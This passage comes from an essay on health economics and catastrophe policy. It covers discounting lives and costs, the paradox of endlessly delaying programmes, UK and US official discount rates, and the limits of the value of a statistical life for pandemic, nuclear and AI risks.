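Many programmes fail this condition. England's first lockdown failed it by a huge margin because cases were growing so fast. A remedy that gets cheaper meets it easily, because each dollar saves more lives later and d is therefore negative. Antiretroviral drugs in the early 2000s were an example, at least in terms of price.

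A further assumption is that the ratio need only include the people whom the programme eventually saves. The programme saves L lives whenever it starts, but a delay changes which people it saves. If a clinic could save 100 people this year and the government opens it ten years late, those 100 die and are left out of the ratio, while the clinic saves 100 others.

### The case for equal rates

Keeler and Cretin concluded that analysts should discount lives and money at the same rate. The exponent is then zero, so delay no longer improves the ratio. According to Attema and colleagues, Weinstein and Stason had earlier argued that two programmes identical except for their dates should get the same priority, which only equal rates guarantee. Equal rates have long been standard practice, though Attema and colleagues think most national guidelines adopted them without proper justification.

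The best argument for discounting lives and money at the same rate is that money not spent on health care today can buy more of it later. The government can invest the money or use it to reduce its debt, as *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* (Claxton, Asaria and colleagues, 2019) explains. At 3.5%, the $100,000 that saves one life today grows to $141,000 in ten years and saves 1.41 lives at the same price. An analyst who discounts lives at 1.5% counts each of those later lives as 0.86 of a life today, which makes 1.22 in total, so waiting looks better. Discounting the later lives at 3.5% as well makes them together worth exactly one life today.

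Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, reply that this confuses a constraint with an objective. The return on investment limits what a government can do with its money, but it doesn't determine how much the government should care about people at different dates. The market rate is the right discount rate only if society has already divided its resources between generations in the best possible way, and they see little reason to think it has.

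The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2019), in *Discounting future health*, adds that there is no single discount rate for money. If rice is becoming plentiful faster than beans, rice has the higher discount rate, and the rate for "money" is an average over many such goods. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra sack of rice will do less for them than it does for people now. An extra QALY will do them about as much good as it does people now, because health economists designed the QALY scale to be roughly proportional to well-being. Greaves still thinks health should have a positive discount rate, partly because better treatments may make today's programme redundant, but she says it could be lower or higher than the rate for money.

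These objections seem right. Equal rates also solve less than they appear to. The official who chose the start date by cost per life would no longer put off starting forever, but he would be indifferent between starting today and starting in a hundred years, even though people would die while he waited.

### A life that becomes more valuable

One reply accepts the lower rate for lives but denies that it leads to endless delay. Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, argue that analysts who value health in money should discount it at the same rate as costs. But if analysts count lives or QALYs, and the value of each one is rising, they can validly account for the rise by using a lower rate for health. On this view, the paradox is irrelevant to choosing the rate.

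The value of a life is expected to rise because people will pay more for their health as they get richer. If that value grows at rate g and money is discounted at rate r, lives should be discounted at s = r − g. With g at 2%, a life worth $10 million today will be worth $12.2 million in ten years. Discounted at 3.5%, that is $8.6 million today, the same as keeping the value at $10 million and discounting at 1.5%. Analysts should use only one of these methods, because using both counts the same growth twice. The US health and transport departments raise their VSL as incomes grow, so they should not also lower the discount rate for lives.

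The 22% improvement is then real in one sense, because the later programme does produce more value per dollar. But a government should care about the total value left after costs, and Fleurbaey and Zuber show that endless delay cannot maximise that. Write V for the value of a life today. Measured in money, a programme that starts in D years has a net present value of:

V × L × e^(−sD) − C × e^(−rD)

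If both rates are positive, both terms shrink towards zero as D grows, so a programme that the government never starts is worth nothing. Fleurbaey and Zuber use 3% for costs and 1% for lives. With these rates, the annual growth rate of the programme's net benefit at its start date falls towards 2% as the delay lengthens. Because they discount that benefit at 3% a year, further delay eventually lowers its present value.

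A limited delay can still be best. Waiting a year saves rC and loses about s × V × L, which is the timing rule with a different B. With r at 3.5% and s at 1.5%, waiting is better only if the lives are worth less than 2.33 (r/s) times the cost. A programme that just breaks even today, and would save the same number of lives if delayed, should therefore wait about 42 years, until the rising value of life makes its benefits 2.33 times its cost. The programme in the table saves a life for $100,000. If a life is worth $10 million, its benefits are 100 times its cost, so it should start at once.

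The argument fails if s is zero. A life saved later then counts as much as one saved now, and waiting still saves the interest. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept that endless delay is then best under the formula, but they argue that no sensible planner would follow it for long. As programmes are put off, people alive today become worse off compared with those who come later, so their health takes priority and the discount rate for health rises above zero. They concede that a rate fixed at zero lacks this correction. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures how much health the world loses to illness and early death, changed its discount rate from 3% to zero. That may be fine for measurement, but a ministry that used a zero rate to choose start dates would run into the problem of endless delay.

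### What the postponed money would buy

Greaves questions whether the money would save the lives that the paradox assumes. The paradox requires a disease that is worth treating today, and whose future patients will go untreated unless today's government invests money for them. But a positive discount rate for money normally means that people will be richer. A richer health service will pay more for each QALY, so it will treat any disease that is worth treating now, with or without the invested money. The extra money would instead buy a treatment that narrowly missed the future budget because it gives less health per dollar.

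In the formula, d is then larger than it looked. If the cost of one more QALY rises by 2% a year, d is about 2%, which offsets the gap between discount rates of 3.5% and 1.5% and removes the whole advantage of waiting.

As Greaves says, this reply relies on governments setting health budgets correctly and spending them on the right things. Governments often fail to do this. A treatment can be well worth funding and still not reach patients for years, as happened with nevirapine in South Africa. The reply is strong for a hospital budget in a well-run system but much weaker for a new kind of programme with no established budget.

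Claxton and colleagues deal with the same issue by changing what analysts report. Suppose a health service can produce one more QALY for $50,000. A bill of $10 million then deprives other patients of 200 QALYs. If the price of a QALY rises by 2% a year, the same bill in ten years will deprive them of only 164, so future costs do matter less. Some analysts allow for this by discounting costs at a higher rate than health. Claxton and colleagues advise against it because it hides an assumption about future health care inside a discount rate. They recommend listing the health gained and lost each year and discounting both at the same rate. Delay is then easy to see, since the list shows no health gained until the programme starts.

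Attema and colleagues point out that nobody has ever observed endless postponement, even in Britain and the Netherlands when they discounted health at a lower rate than costs. They conclude that the paradox has little practical relevance, though they grant that this does not refute the theory. The evidence is fairly weak, because a body like NICE usually decides whether to fund a treatment now, not which decade to start in, and so has little opportunity to make the mistake. When a danger has never struck, people often do argue about when to start spending on protection.

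### When the catastrophe comes first

Greaves's reply does not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, since there would be no later patients and no richer health service to treat them. A worse problem with the ratio here is that the size of the danger does not affect how good the delay looks.

Take the country of 10 million people again, with a hazard rate h for a catastrophe that would kill them all, and a safety programme that would cut the rate by 40% and cost $5 billion. If the government postpones the programme for D years, the programme will start only if the country survives that long, which has a probability of e^(−hD). The expected cost falls by this factor, because nobody pays the bill after a catastrophe. The expected number of lives the programme saves falls by the same factor, because there is nobody left to save. The factor cancels out of the ratio. At 3.5% and 1.5%, a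 ten-year delay gives:

| Hazard rate without the programme | Hazard rate with it | Change in lives saved per dollar | Extra expected deaths during the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.06% | +22% | 40,000 |
| 1% a year | 0.6% | +22% | 369,000 |
| 10% a year | 6% | +22% | 1.8 million |

The ratio improves by 22% in every row, even where the country has only a 37% chance of surviving until the programme starts. If the government sets the money aside now and would lose it in a catastrophe, the exponent becomes (r − s − h)D. This reduces the apparent gain from delay, but at a hazard rate of 1% delay still looks 11% better than starting now.

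An analyst with no base rate can calculate the 22% from two discount rates and a date, but can't calculate the last column because that requires a hazard rate. So for an unprecedented danger, the analyst has only the figure that leaves out the people who die during the delay.

A net-benefit test includes them because it compares the two start dates over the same years. At a hazard rate of 1%, the delay reduces the expected present value of the cost by about $1.8 billion and adds 369,000 expected deaths, saving about $4,900 per additional death. A government that values a life at more than that should not wait.

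Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar problem in choosing the size of a dam. One that costs 6,000 earns 11.2% a year, and a larger one that costs 7,000 earns 11.1%. At a discount rate of 10%, the larger dam is still the better choice because its net present value is 750, compared with 700 for the smaller one. They solve the problem by treating each addition to the dam as a separate project. Ten years of earlier protection is likewise a separate project, which costs $1.8 billion and reduces expected deaths by 369,000.

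The one-year rule also gives a break-even probability. At 3.5%, waiting a year saves $175 million. With 10 million lives at stake, each valued at $10 million, the programme should start now if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 1.75 in a million. At a hazard rate of 1%, the programme cuts the yearly risk by 4,000 in a million, so waiting would be better only if the value of a life were over 2,000 times lower.

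Waiting can still be right if the hazard is close to zero today and rises later, as it might for a technology that nobody has built yet. The small filter with the growing population is an example. But if safety research takes five years to produce anything usable, delaying it by a year now loses a year of protection five years from now, so the government has to start well before the hazard reaches the break-even level. The rule also leaves out anything useful the government might learn by waiting.

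Jones's model has a single risk at the end of the decade. The lives at stake are at the same date whenever the government spends, so the discount rate for lives does not affect when it should spend. If late work is as effective as early work, the government should earn interest on the money and spend it at the last possible moment. Leaving aside what it might learn by waiting, it should spend early only if each year of delay reduces the effect of a dollar of safety work by more than 3.5%.

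## What the choice of discount rate changes

Discount rates come partly from ethics and partly from forecasts. Governments that need a rate for money often start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. The British Treasury's version is:

r = δ + μg + L

The discount rate is δ + μg + L, where δ is pure time preference, μ measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer, g is the yearly growth of real consumption per person, and L is an allowance for catastrophes, which the textbook formula omits. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) puts δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, which gives a rate of 3.5%.

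Even at a pure time preference of 0.5% per year, a person's welfare 139 years from now counts half as much as the same welfare today, solely because it comes later.

The wealth effect, μg, discounts later money because later people are expected to be richer, which doesn't require caring less about them. When μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for a person with twice the income. At 2% growth, incomes double in 35 years, so a pound that arrives then does half as much good as a pound now. With μ at 2, it would do a quarter as much. If incomes were shrinking, g would be negative and the same term would give later money more weight.

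Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, re-estimated these numbers for the Treasury. They lower g to 1.5%, roughly in line with British growth over the last 50 years, and raise μ to 1.25, which leaves the wealth effect almost unchanged at 1.875%. They also subtract 0.5% for rare disasters, because savings are worth far more to a society that has just become much poorer. Suppose, for example, that incomes have a 1 in 275 chance of halving each year. With μ at 1.25, a pound does 2.4 times as much good after such a collapse, so that chance alone raises the expected value of next year's pound by about 0.5%.

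With δ still at 0.5%, the formula now gives 1.875%. Freeman and Groom treat this as a rough guide, compare it with the return on inflation-linked government bonds (slightly over 2%) and settle on 2%. They then add 1 percentage point, for a total of 3%, because the benefits of a typical public project are largest when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

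Pure time preference and the chance of extinction reduce the weight of later welfare by the same arithmetic. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate economics for the British government, discounts welfare at 0.1% a year. Greaves explains that Nicholas Stern chose this rate because he put the yearly chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change at 0.1%, not because he thought later people matter less. If humanity died out, money spent on the climate would help nobody.

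Stern's discount rate of 0.1% a year is low, but it is rather pessimistic as a forecast, since it implies a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century. A critic can dispute that forecast with evidence about asteroids or pandemics, but the same evidence would be no use against someone who discounts the future simply because they care less about later people.

The 1% in L is harder to interpret. According to Freeman and Groom, it mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in "unspecified quantities". If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century, which the Treasury presumably doesn't believe. They recommend keeping the 1% but redefining it as the allowance for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. Analysts would then account for obsolescence when estimating each project's benefits.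 That approach seems right for AI safety research, because it lets analysts argue openly about how much of the work on today's models will carry over to later ones.

An analyst who models a catastrophe explicitly has to remove the allowance for it from the discount rate. Suppose the country of 10 million faces a hazard rate of 1% a year, which gives it a 60.5% chance of surviving 50 years, and assume for the moment that L is entirely an allowance for this hazard. Without L, the 3.5% rate becomes 2.5%, and a benefit in year 50 has a weight of 0.29 × 0.605, or 0.18. If the analyst leaves L in and also multiplies by the chance of survival, the hazard is counted twice and the weight falls by a further 38%, to 0.11.

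Leaving the hazard only in the rate is a worse mistake, at least for safety spending, because the spending is meant to reduce the hazard. A programme that cuts the annual hazard from 1% to 0.6% raises the chance of surviving 50 years from 60.5% to 74.0%. With a fixed L, year 50 gets the same weight whether or not the programme exists, so the calculation omits most of the programme's benefit. The AI hazard should therefore be included as an explicit survival probability, and the rate should cover only catastrophes that the programme can't affect.

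Greaves finds a related problem in how analysts discount life-years. They normally discount each lost year according to when the person would have lived it, so at a 5% rate, a death today that takes away 60 healthy years counts as a loss of only 19. But most of the uncertainties that justify discounting, such as a hospital closing or a better treatment appearing, stop mattering once the person is dead. Of these uncertainties, only the chance that a catastrophe would have killed the same person anyway justifies discounting the years after the death.

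### Lives that gain value as incomes rise

A growing VSL lowers the net discount rate for deaths, as Gravelle and Smith argued. If η is the percentage by which the VSL rises when incomes rise by 1%, that rate is:

s = r − ηg = δ + L + (μ − η)g

When η equals μ, growth cancels out. With the Treasury's old numbers that leaves 1.5%, the rate its February 2026 guidance sets for effects on health and life. The Treasury omits the wealth effect because it reasons that an extra year of life does people as much good when they are richer. Freeman and Groom accept the logic but find the method needlessly complicated. They would have departments convert each year's health effects into money, raise the value of health by 2% a year and apply the standard rate. Under the old numbers, this gives about the same present value.

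At a standard discount rate of 3%, the assumed growth of the VSL matters as much as the rate itself. A death in 50 years has a weight of 0.61 if the VSL grows by 2% a year, 0.48 if it grows by 1.5%, and 0.23 if it doesn't grow at all. EPA adjusts its central VSL only for inflation, so at a 3% rate the weight is 0.23. Freeman and Groom would accept 2% VSL growth as a default although they expect incomes to grow by only 1.5%, which implies an η of 1.33. They recommend that the Treasury measure η properly.

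The cancellation would matter even more if AI made economies grow by 10% a year, a case Jones has studied. The wealth effect would then push the discount rate for money above 10%, but the rate for lives would hardly change if η stayed close to μ.

### Rates that decline with time

Nobody knows the right discount rate for a century from now, because nobody knows how fast incomes will be growing then. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. For a benefit one year away, the average of 3% is a good approximation. For a benefit ten years away, averaging the weights at the two rates is equivalent to using a single rate of 2.8%. A benefit 100 years away has a weight of 0.370 at 1% and 0.008 at 5%. The average weight is 0.189, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. The further ahead the benefit is, the more its expected weight depends on the lower rate, because its weight at the higher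 rate is close to zero.

This is why the Treasury uses a rate that falls in steps. Under the February guidance, it was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125. Freeman and Groom tested the reasoning on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to lower the long-run discount rate much. The possibility of persistently lower growth does lower it, and many of the people they surveyed expect growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

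They recommend 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% for the same three periods. Each rate applies only to the years in its own period, so a benefit in year 100 is discounted at all three rates in turn and has a weight of 0.078, compared with 0.052 at a constant 3%. Beyond 125 years, they think the results are so sensitive to small changes in the assumptions that officials should drop the schedule and analyse welfare directly.

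Viscusi opposes lower discount rates for later generations. He considers it already quite generous to count their gains and losses at the ordinary rate, since they will probably be richer and people today might prefer to ignore them. His objection applies to lowering the rate as a favour to them, but not to the argument from uncertainty, which only averages over the rates that might turn out to be right.

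A drawback of a declining schedule is that a government may abandon a plan without having learned anything new. It discounts years 31 to 60 at 2.5% today, but in 30 years they will be the near future and it will discount them at 3%. Changing the plan is sensible, however, if the government has learned in the meantime that growth will stay high.

### The rates in force

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the British government's manual for judging spending proposals. The Treasury updated the manual's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, cutting the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

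| Rules | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury, standard | 3% | Replaced 3.5% in October 2026 |
| UK Treasury, health and life | 1.5% for the first 30 years | Guidance of February 2026 |
| NICE, health | 3.5% | Replaced 1.5% in 2004 |
| US Circular A-4, 2003 version | 3% and 7% | In force again since 2025 |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 version | 2% | Revoked in January 2025 |

NICE has its own discount rate, and it is hard to predict whether NICE will follow the Treasury. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion from York Health Economics Consortium, Hayden Holmes says the basis for NICE's rate is unclear.

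In the United States, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 sets discount rates of 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. The White House budget office proposed a single rate of 1.7% in April 2023 and raised it to 2% in the final version that November, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), one of the eight experts who reviewed the draft, writes that the new version ended in January 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it and reinstated the 2003 version. The economic case for returning to 3% looks weak, because one common market measure of the return on safe investments had been below 3% in every quarter from 2003 until the revision.

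Freeman and Groom propose discounting "social insurance" projects at 1.5%, falling to 1% after 30 years. These projects, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, protect society against severe shocks and pay off most when everything else is going badly, so the proposal bears directly on safety spending. A benefit that arrives in 30 years gets 55% more weight at 1.5% than at the standard 3%.

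Freeman and Groom's argument seems to apply to protection against an AI disaster, as long as people survive it. A long failure of the power grid, for example, would leave a poorer society in which each pound matters more, which is the situation they describe. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to be poorer. Freeman and Groom want explicit welfare analysis for the largest and most complex projects anyway, and preventing extinction would surely be one of them.

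### How much a later death weighs

At constant rates, and with a VSL that doesn't grow, the death of one person has these weights today:

| Years until the death | 1.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 7% | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.034 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.0012 | 196 |

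For a danger expected within 20 years, moving across the official range of discount rates changes the result by less than a factor of three, and other inputs are much less certain. In Jones's model, for example, the discount rate can change the weight on a ten-year risk by a factor of 1.7, while his cautious 1% estimate of the risk is a fifth to a tenth of the researchers' median estimates.

The discount rate also affects the break-even probability more when the danger is further away. Suppose a programme costs $5 billion today and reduces a one-time risk that everyone in a country of 10 million will die. If each life is valued at $10 million and there is no discounting, the programme has to cut the risk by 50 in a million to break even. If the danger is ten years away, the required cut is 58 in a million at 1.5% and 98 in a million at 7%. If it is 100 years away, the required cut is 222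 in a million at 1.5% and about 43,000 in a million, or more than four percentage points, at 7%.

For still later harm, the choice of rate can outweigh the size of the harm. Viscusi cites a calculation by two critics of cost-benefit analysis, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, in which a 5% rate makes the death of a billion people in 500 years less serious than one death today. He thinks the steep decline in weights is not alarming, because it follows from treating all effects consistently. But the 5% rate would have to be justified for all 500 years. If 4 percentage points of it come from growth, with μ at 1, incomes would have to be about 300 million times higher by then.

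A low discount rate favours whatever pays off late, which isn't always the cautious option. Viscusi's example is the US Bureau of Reclamation, which preferred rates such as 2.5% because they made its dams look worthwhile, including dams that flooded scenic areas and killed fish. A low rate would also favour many of the hoped-for benefits of AI, because they too would come late.

A catastrophe in the near future can also cause losses for centuries afterwards, because if everyone in the country dies in year 10, nobody will be born there later. If the population would otherwise have stayed at 10 million for ever, the life-years lost from year 10 on have a present value of 574 million at 1.5% and 73 million at 7%. The choice of rate now changes the loss by a factor of eight instead of 1.7. These figures count people who will never exist, and whether they should count is a separate dispute.

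### The case for zero pure time preference

Greaves reports that pure time preference is unpopular among moral philosophers and economists who work on foundations, while many applied theorists accept it. The case against it is that pain in 2126 will be as bad for the person who feels it as pain in 2026 is, and a government whose decisions affect both people has no obvious reason to prefer one because of the date.

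The Stern Review concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a policy irreversibly moves large amounts of wealth from the future to the present. In its February guidance, the Treasury therefore asks for a second calculation without pure time preference (δ) when a project runs beyond 50 years, which raises the weight of a benefit in year 50 from 0.20 to 0.25. Freeman and Groom would have officials replace this test with a list of the project's undiscounted benefits by date, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

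Defenders of a positive rate mostly appeal to partiality. People may favour their family over strangers, so perhaps a society may favour its present members over its descendants. Greaves doubts that this applies to public decisions, although she notes that people who are not yet born have paid nothing into today's health budget. Partiality is also a poor justification for a discount rate because it would favour people who are alive now, while a discount rate also reduces the weight given to those same people's health in 40 years.

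The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that without pure time preference, people today would have to save about two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. A simple growth model can produce such a number. If capital always earns a return r, and δ and L are zero, the Ramsey formula makes consumption grow at r/μ. To grow that fast, the economy has to save 1/μ of its income, which is two-thirds when μ is 1.5.

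This is a difficulty, but a small δ does little to fix it. With a 5% return and δ at 0.5%, the share saved falls only to 60%, and reaching 20% would take a δ of 3.5%. Raising μ to 3 cuts the share to a third even with δ at zero. In this model, then, extreme saving results largely from assuming that income loses its value slowly as people get richer, so it is a weak argument for the Treasury's 0.5%.

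### The eradication paradox

A second objection to zero discounting is that it gives infinite value to benefits that never end. Suppose a disease kills one person a year and a campaign could eradicate it for good. If analysts discount deaths at a rate s, eradication is worth 1/s lives today, which is about 67 at 1.5%, 1,000 at 0.1%, and infinite at zero. A health service using a zero rate that could either eradicate this disease or save 100,000 patients this year would have to choose eradication and let the patients die. If one such disease killed one person a year and another killed a million, eradicating either would have infinite benefits, so analysts could not rank the two campaigns by their totals.

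Any constant yearly chance of extinction makes the sum finite, even without a pure discount rate. This paradox therefore doesn't show that health needs such a rate, though Greaves notes that people often take it to. At Stern's 0.1% a year, eradication is worth 1,000 lives, so the 100,000 patients take priority. Better medicine would probably also have made the disease less deadly at some point, which reduces the total further.

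The extinction hazard keeps the expected total finite only if it persists. If humanity gets through a dangerous century and the hazard then falls towards zero quickly enough, the benefits have some chance of lasting for ever, and the expected total is infinite again. A finite but extremely long future gives almost the same result in practice, because eradication would still take priority over nearly any treatment for people alive now.

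The loss from delay is easier to handle than the total benefit. Postponing the eradication campaign by two years loses two lives, even at a zero discount rate, because the disease is gone from the third year on either way. Extinction is different because the loss continues in every later year that the country would have survived. In the earlier example, a two-year delay in cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.6% added 0.79 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the AI hazard then disappeared and only Stern's 0.1% remained, the country could expect about 10 billion more life-years, and the delay would reduce that by about 79 million. If the AI hazard stayed at 0.6% a year forever, the country could expect only 1.4 billion life-years, and the delay would reduce that by about 11 million.

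With no discounting and no remaining hazard, the expected loss from the delay is infinite for any added risk above zero, even one in a billion.

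## Putting a value on losses of catastrophic size

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from small payments for tiny changes in risk. At $10 million per life, cutting a person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,000, which many Americans could pay. Cutting it by 1 percentage point is worth $100,000, which is the figure Jones starts from and more than a year of US GDP per person. A cut of 10 percentage points would be worth $1 million, and escaping certain death would be worth $10 million, or nearly 120 years of GDP per person.

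Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of deaths must fail for large enough losses, because people can't pay money they will never have. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that a VSL applied to a whole population can easily exceed the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They call the VSL a local measure, meaning it holds for small changes in risk. They cite work by Hugonnier and colleagues, who used data on about 8,000 people and estimated a VSL of $8.4 million, but a maximum payment to avoid certain death of only $447,000.

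A second effect works in the opposite direction. People who will probably die anyway have little reason to save money, so they will pay more for each percentage point of risk reduction. If money is useless to people after death, this effect doubles the VSL at a 50% risk of dying but raises it by only about 1% at a 1% risk. For the risks that most AI forecasts describe, the limit on what people can afford matters more.

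### How willingness to pay bends

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, calculated how much this limit matters in a real case. (Jones is the same economist.) They asked what share of one year's consumption everyone should be willing to give up to avoid the deaths from an unchecked epidemic. Their first approximation is:

share of a year's consumption = death rate × value of a year of life × years lost per death

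"Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths" uses a death rate of 0.44%, in line with an antibody study in Indiana. It values a year of life at six times a person's yearly consumption, based on the EPA's value of a statistical life, and estimates that the average victim would lose 14.5 years. Multiplying these three figures gives a loss equal to 38% of a year's consumption.

This approximation treats every dollar as equally painful to give up, but people cut the least important things first, so each further cut hurts more. Hall and colleagues set μ, the Ramsey formula's measure of this effect, at 2, so a person whose consumption has halved values the next dollar four times as much. If x is the first approximation, the corrected share is x/(1 + x), which is 28%. With a higher death rate of 0.81%, from an early Imperial College London study, the correction lowers the share from 70% to 41%.

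The 28% is what a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept, not a survey result. It ranges from 24% to 31% as the value of a year of life goes from five to seven times consumption. It also changes fairly little with μ, from 32% if μ is 1 to 25% if μ is 3. Disagreement about deaths matters far more. Another economist, Luigi Zingales, valued the lives at stake at $65 trillion, compared with $6.1 trillion for Hall and colleagues' 41%, mostly because he assumed 7.2 million deaths instead of 2.7 million and 50 lost years per death instead of 14.5.

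The same correction can be applied to Jones's 1%. With a VSL of $10 million, yearly consumption of $45,000 a head and no discounting, one person's willingness to pay is:

| Risk of death avoided | VSL × risk | If paid in one year | If paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $980 | $998 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,200 | $9,800 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $31,000 | $82,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $43,000 | $310,000 |

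The correction hardly matters for risks of the size EPA deals with. For a 1% risk, it removes more than two-thirds of the value if people must pay within a year, but less than a fifth if they can spread the payments over ten years. So $100,000 is a fair approximation for a decade of safety spending, even though nobody could pay it all at once. For a 10% risk, simple multiplication is badly wrong over either period.

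The table makes the evidence for the correction look stronger than it is. Studies find that the VSL rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% when incomes rise by 1%. Most work in finance and macroeconomics supports a μ above 1, but as Martin and Pindyck acknowledge, Louis Kaplow has shown that such values are inconsistent with a response this small.

### Why the values of separate catastrophes do not add up

A country usually faces several dangers at once, and spending to avert one changes the value of averting the next. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives a simple example. Two catastrophes will strike at a known future date, and each will halve consumption, so without any action consumption will fall from 1 today to 0.25 at that date. Averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date.

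With μ at 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates, and a number closer to zero is better:

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe, because consumption of 0.6 today and 0.3 later also gives −5. If averting each one takes 35% of consumption, each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the best choice is to avert exactly one of them.

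Society should pay at most 60% of consumption to avert both catastrophes, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two values. Most of the difference arises because paying 40% of consumption and then 40% of what remains takes only 64% in total. The other four percentage points arise because averting the first catastrophe makes the future richer, so protecting it from the second is worth less. The second measure is then worth 33% of what remains, slightly less than its price. If each measure instead took 35% of the original consumption, for a total of 70%, buying both would be worse than doing nothing.

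The dependence can also raise the value of averting a catastrophe. Society would pay 33% to avert one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other threatened too. An unaddressed danger therefore makes it more valuable to avert the others, provided μ is above 1.

Adopting measures in order, starting with the best, can still lead to the wrong choice. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting either of the other two is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first, but the best choice is to avert only the second and third.

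Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The amounts worth paying to avert each one alone add up to 46% of consumption, but averting all seven is worth only 34%. With μ at 2, society should avert five and accept the climate catastrophe and the earthquakes, even though averting either one alone is worth more than it costs. With μ at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck describe these inputs as speculative, so the list is no guide to policy, though it shows that a single assumption about the value of extra income can reverse the ranking.

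None of this matters much when the measures are few and small compared with the economy. A programme that costs a tenth of a percent of GDP and is worth a few times that can be judged separately.

### From lost consumption to lost lives

These examples treat every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. For the dangers on the list of seven that kill people, Martin and Pindyck converted deaths at a fixed rate, counting the death of 1% of the population as a 5% drop in consumption. In their 2020 paper, they model deaths directly and calculate the drop in everyone's consumption that would be equally bad. They set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption, the average in the studies they cite. With μ at 2, an event that kills 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a permanent 26% drop in everyone's consumption. An event that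 kills 10% is as bad as a 41% drop. They estimate that ending the threat of major pandemics would be worth more than 10% of consumption every year.

If the formula is extended to an event that kills everyone, it treats extinction as no worse than an 87.5% drop in everyone's consumption, which would leave an American with about $5,600 a year. Most people would surely choose to live in that poverty rather than die. Martin and Pindyck don't take their formula that far, and they defend using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying.

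That defence can also cover extinction, as long as the analyst values a change in the risk of extinction rather than extinction itself. Even if a danger threatens billions of people, a safety programme may change each person's chance of dying by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The ordinary VSL is then about as reliable as it is for soot reduction, at least as a measure of how much people value their own survival.

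### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a calculation of this kind for the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they estimate an American's risk in four steps:

1. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are judgements and not observed frequencies: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%.
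2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade.
3. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each person's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%.
4. About 6% of Americans will die of other causes in the meantime, which leaves a risk of about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The first step is less precise than the arithmetic implies. Ord's 10% for AI is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and AI could do that by taking power from people without killing 5 billion of them. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley assume that any full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, although Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than the one in the estimate they cite.

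Next they cost a package of measures over ten years:

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences proposed in the 2023 US budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

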